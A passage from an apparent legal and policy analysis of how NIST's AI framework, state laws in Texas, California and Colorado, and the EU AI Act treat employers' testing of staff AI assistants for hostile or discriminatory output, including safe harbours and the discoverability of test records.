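
NIST, a US federal agency that develops technical standards, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and groups the work under four headings:

- **Govern:** decide who is responsible for the system, train them, and set rules for dealing with suppliers.
- **Map:** write down what the system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm.
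- **Measure:** test for those harms in conditions similar to real use, and keep checking after release.
- **Manage:** decide which risks to deal with first, act on them, and keep a way to switch the system off.

In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). It describes 12 risks and suggests just over 200 actions. The risks include hateful content, harmful bias, and faults in components from outside suppliers. Another risk, obscene or degrading content, is mainly about abusive images, so it is less relevant to sexual harassment than its name suggests. The suggested actions include red-teaming, collecting user feedback and keeping records of incidents.

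The firm with 2,000 staff could follow the framework without much difficulty. It would name someone with the power to switch the assistant off, and it would list the archives the assistant can search and the workers most likely to suffer abuse. It would then run its tests, provide a report button, fix the problems it found and test again.

NIST sets no pass mark and lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. A firm could therefore go through every step, find one hostile reply in every 1,000 conversations and accept that rate. NIST does not certify compliance either. A Texas court deciding whether an employer "substantially complies" could check that the employer had followed the process, but would have no official figure to compare the employer's test results with.

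The Texas defence also refers to the "most recent version" of the profile, and the profile may change. In July 2025 the White House recommended that NIST revise the main framework to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. An employer should check which version applies before relying on either document.

### California: testing as evidence

California's rules took effect on 1 October 2025 and cover employers with five or more employees. Section 11009(f) of the California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) forbids employers from using an automated-decision system that discriminates on a protected basis. In such a case, the court can consider evidence, "or the lack of evidence, of anti-bias testing or similar proactive efforts", including the "quality,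 efficacy, recency, and scope" of the effort, its results, and the employer's response to them. Data Protection Report's *California's anti-employment discrimination regulations now include AI, expand retention requirements* (2025) quotes the same clause from the adopted rules.

Lawyers disagree about whether this clause obliges employers to test. Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues write in *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations* that the rules "require anti-bias testing". CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, disagrees in *What Employers Should Know About Automated-Decision System (ADS) Regulations Starting Oct 1*. The clause supports CalChamber's view, because it makes testing relevant without ordering anybody to do it. In a lawsuit the difference would be small, since the claimant could point out that the employer had not tested. The headline of Bloomberg Government's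 *California AI Job Bias Rules Carry ‘Backdoor’ Mandate for Audits* is therefore a fair description.

The clause covers most of what was wrong with Allay's training and is equally useful for judging tests of a staff assistant. If the employer wrote every question in standard English, the scope of the tests was too narrow. If the supplier has since replaced the model, the tests are no longer recent. If the tests revealed racist replies that nobody corrected, the employer's response to the results would count heavily against it.

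However, the clause probably does not apply directly to hostile output. The council defines an automated-decision system as a process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making regarding an employment benefit". An assistant that adds a racist remark to a payslip summary does not make a decision. A worker's lawyer could argue that the assistant had deprived her of an employment benefit, because the definition of that term includes a workplace free of harassment. But the assistant would still have to make or help with a decision about that benefit, and an insult does neither. Her case would be stronger if a manager had asked the assistant whom to promote and its recommendation had included demeaning remarks about her.

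The clause could still influence harassment cases by analogy. California's Fair Employment and Housing Act separately requires employers to take all reasonable steps necessary to prevent harassment, and a worker who proves harassment can also sue for breach of that duty. A judge deciding whether the employer should have tested its assistant could sensibly use the council's list, although the council wrote it for a different kind of claim.

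### Colorado: a defence that never took effect

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) came closest to a general standard of care for deployers. It applied to high-risk systems, which make or substantially influence important decisions about people, including employment decisions. Deployers had to take reasonable care to guard against known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination.

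If the attorney general sued, the court would presume that the deployer had used reasonable care, provided that the deployer had run a risk management programme, assessed the system's impact every year and within 90 days of a substantial change, checked annually for discrimination, and notified the people affected. The attorney general could try to rebut the presumption. Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees could avoid several of these duties if they met conditions such as not training the system on their own data.

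A separate defence was available to a deployer that "discovers and cures" a violation through feedback it had encouraged, red-teaming or internal review. To use it, the deployer also had to comply with the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, or with an equivalent. This defence was better drafted than the Texas one because the deployer had to correct the violation as well as find it. A deployer that discovered discrimination also had to tell the attorney general within 90 days.

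None of this took effect. A federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026), and the governor signed the repeal on 14 May, about six weeks before the 30 June start date (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by xAI, the maker of Grok, could delay that date.

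DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new Act drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The Act also removes the presumption and the testing defence. Suppliers will have to give deployers documents about a system's known limitations, and deployers will have to notify people when using the system for important decisions. Complying with these requirements "is not a defense" to a breach of any other law.

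Most staff assistants will fall outside the new Act. It excludes technology that answers questions or generates content in ordinary language, provided that nobody has configured or intended it for use in decisions such as hiring and that an acceptable-use policy prohibits that use. An employer can therefore keep its assistant outside the Act partly by adopting such a policy, even if staff never read it. If a manager ignored the policy and used the assistant to rank job applicants, the exclusion might no longer apply, because the manager would have intended the prohibited use.

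The new Act's rule on dividing fault covers only discrimination claims over important decisions that an AI system materially influenced, though it would also be useful for hostile output. In the claims it covers, the court divides fault between the developer (the supplier) and the deployer (the employer). If the court awarded a worker $100,000 and found the employer 70% at fault and the supplier 30%, the employer would owe $70,000 and the supplier $30,000, unless existing law let her recover the whole sum from either of them. The supplier is liable only if the employer used the system in a way the supplier had intended, advertised or agreed to. Neither company can use an indemnity to pass on liability for its own discriminatory acts or omissions, but each can insure against that liability.

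The rule assigns the worker a share of the fault only if existing law already does. This limit is sensible because mock jurors in a study by Nguyen and colleagues readily shifted blame from the AI system to the victim or the user. If a court divided fault for a hostile reply as the rule does, the employer would bear more of it for a careless system prompt, and the supplier would bear more for changing the model without notice.

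### The European Union: training now, deployers' duties later

Under the EU's AI Act, testing a system does not give an employer a defence. An insulted worker cannot claim compensation under the Act either, and would have to rely on her own country's harassment law. The Act is still relevant because the duties it imposes show what European legislators expect of a careful deployer.

Article 4 sets the duty that most clearly covers an ordinary staff assistant. From 2 February 2025, it required suppliers and deployers to make sure, as far as they could, that staff who worked with AI systems knew enough about them. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, relaxed this duty. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, companies must still promote adequate knowledge of AI but no longer have to ensure a specific level. An employer could comply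 with a short course that included how to report an offensive reply. That would be a useful precaution, but it would not stop the assistant from insulting staff.

Article 26 goes much further, but only for high-risk systems. A deployer must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, and have competent people with the necessary authority oversee it. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the supplier and the authorities and suspend use. An employer must also inform the affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

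These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by EU safety rules.

Most staff assistants will remain outside Article 26 even then. The employment category covers systems intended for use in recruitment, promotion or dismissal, in monitoring performance, or in allocating tasks based on behaviour or personal traits. An assistant that drafts letters and finds documents does none of this. If an employer used it to write appraisals or assign shifts, the assistant might fall into the category, and the employer would then have to do much more than train its staff.

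Testing can still help a company that breaks the Act, because national authorities must consider its technical and organisational precautions when they set a fine. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus extends the legal basis for processing personal data in certain kinds of bias detection. This could help an employer check whether its assistant treats workers of different religions or ethnic origins equally.

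### Whether a safe harbour is a good idea

The best argument for a safe harbour is that it gives employers a reason to look for faults. Without one, an employer that tests its assistant and finds racist replies has notice of the problem, while an employer that never tested can say it did not know. A lawyer might therefore advise a client against thorough testing. Colorado's 2024 defence would have reversed that incentive, at least in suits by the attorney general, because a deployer that found and corrected a violation would have been better off than one that had never looked.

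Massachusetts has used a similar idea in employment law since July 2018. An employer there has a defence to a claim of unequal pay between men and women if it reviewed its pay in good faith during the previous three years and can show reasonable progress towards removing the gaps. The review must be reasonable in detail and scope. Unlike the Texas and Colorado defences, this one applies to lawsuits brought by workers themselves. But an employer can use its payroll to show that a pay gap is shrinking. It would find it much harder to show that an assistant's hostile replies had fallen from 22 to 11 in every 2.2 million conversations.

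A safe harbour is also supposed to provide certainty, which a small employer without lawyers would value most. The existing laws have provided little. NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable. Colorado's legislators repealed the state's 2024 Act weeks before it was due to start, after some companies had already prepared for it. The EU postponed its high-risk duties partly because standards and guidance were late, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*.

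The main objection is that employers would only do the paperwork, as Edelman thought had happened with harassment policies. A firm could complete an impact assessment every year without changing its assistant. Standards also go out of date. NIST published its generative AI profile a year before Grok's antisemitic posts, and an employer that tested only for the risks on a 2024 list could miss a fault that was well known in the industry by 2026. Referring to the latest version, as Texas does, solves this only if NIST keeps the profile current.

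If the defence applies only to penalties, the state collects less money when it succeeds, but the worker can still sue. If it applies to the worker's own claim, a successful defence leaves her without compensation for an insult from software that her employer chose and controlled.

It therefore seems sensible to protect employers from penalties when they find and correct their own faults. For a worker's claim, California's approach is better, because a court can give a thorough test more credit than a superficial one. The British government's power to list reasonable steps is closer to California's approach, since an employer that follows the list may still have to do more. Employers would have less certainty than under a safe harbour, but courts already judge employers' training this way.

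### Whether test records can hurt the employer that made them

In Britain and the United States, a party to a lawsuit can usually obtain the other side's relevant documents. A test in which the assistant produced racist replies would be relevant to what the employer knew.

Destroying the records would be unwise and possibly unlawful. The California Civil Rights Council requires employers to keep data from automated-decision systems for four years. Once they know of a complaint, they must keep all relevant records until the case is over. Those rules may not cover an ordinary AI assistant for staff, but any American employer that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence or risk being penalised by a judge.

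An employer might instead ask its lawyers to commission the tests, hoping legal privilege will keep the results confidential. Privilege protects legal advice and documents prepared for litigation, and a routine test before release is usually neither. In *Waugh v British Railways Board* (1979), a widow wanted the railway's internal report on the accident that killed her husband. The House of Lords ordered the railway to disclose it because the report was also meant to help prevent further accidents, and preparing for litigation was not its dominant purpose. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the federal appeals court for California and other western states refused to protect a shipping company's routine safety reviews from disclosure, because it thought companies had enough reasons to carry them out without a guarantee of confidentiality.

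An employer also cannot show a court its good results and withhold the bad ones. American courts generally hold that an employer that relies on an internal investigation for the Faragher/Ellerth defence gives up privilege over that investigation. The same reasoning should apply to tests, so if an employer produced 3,000 clean results, the worker's lawyer could ask for the earlier runs that were not clean.

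Legislators can give employers some protection from having their own tests used against them. Under Colorado's 2024 Act, a deployer could have given its impact assessment to the attorney general without waiving privilege, and the public could not have obtained it under the state's open-records law. Massachusetts goes further. A worker there cannot use an employer's pay review as evidence of a violation that happened before the review or in the six months after it, or two years if the employer has begun to carry out a plan to correct the gaps. A similar rule for AI tests would encourage employers to test honestly, but it could also deprive a worker of her best evidence. The time limit would therefore be important, and an employer that found a fault and ignored it should get no protection.

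Even without such a rule, the records are mainly dangerous to employers that ignore them. Suppose the hypothetical firm finds 6 racist replies in 3,000 tests. At that rate, 0.2%, the assistant would produce about 4,400 hostile conversations a year. If the firm releases it anyway, the record will be very strong evidence against the firm. If the firm instead traces all six replies to one email archive, disconnects the archive and gets no hostile replies in 3,000 new tests, the same record will be evidence that it looked for a fault and corrected it.

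Since 3,000 clean tests cannot rule out rarer abuse, before the release the firm should also write down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what it will do if a worker reports abuse.
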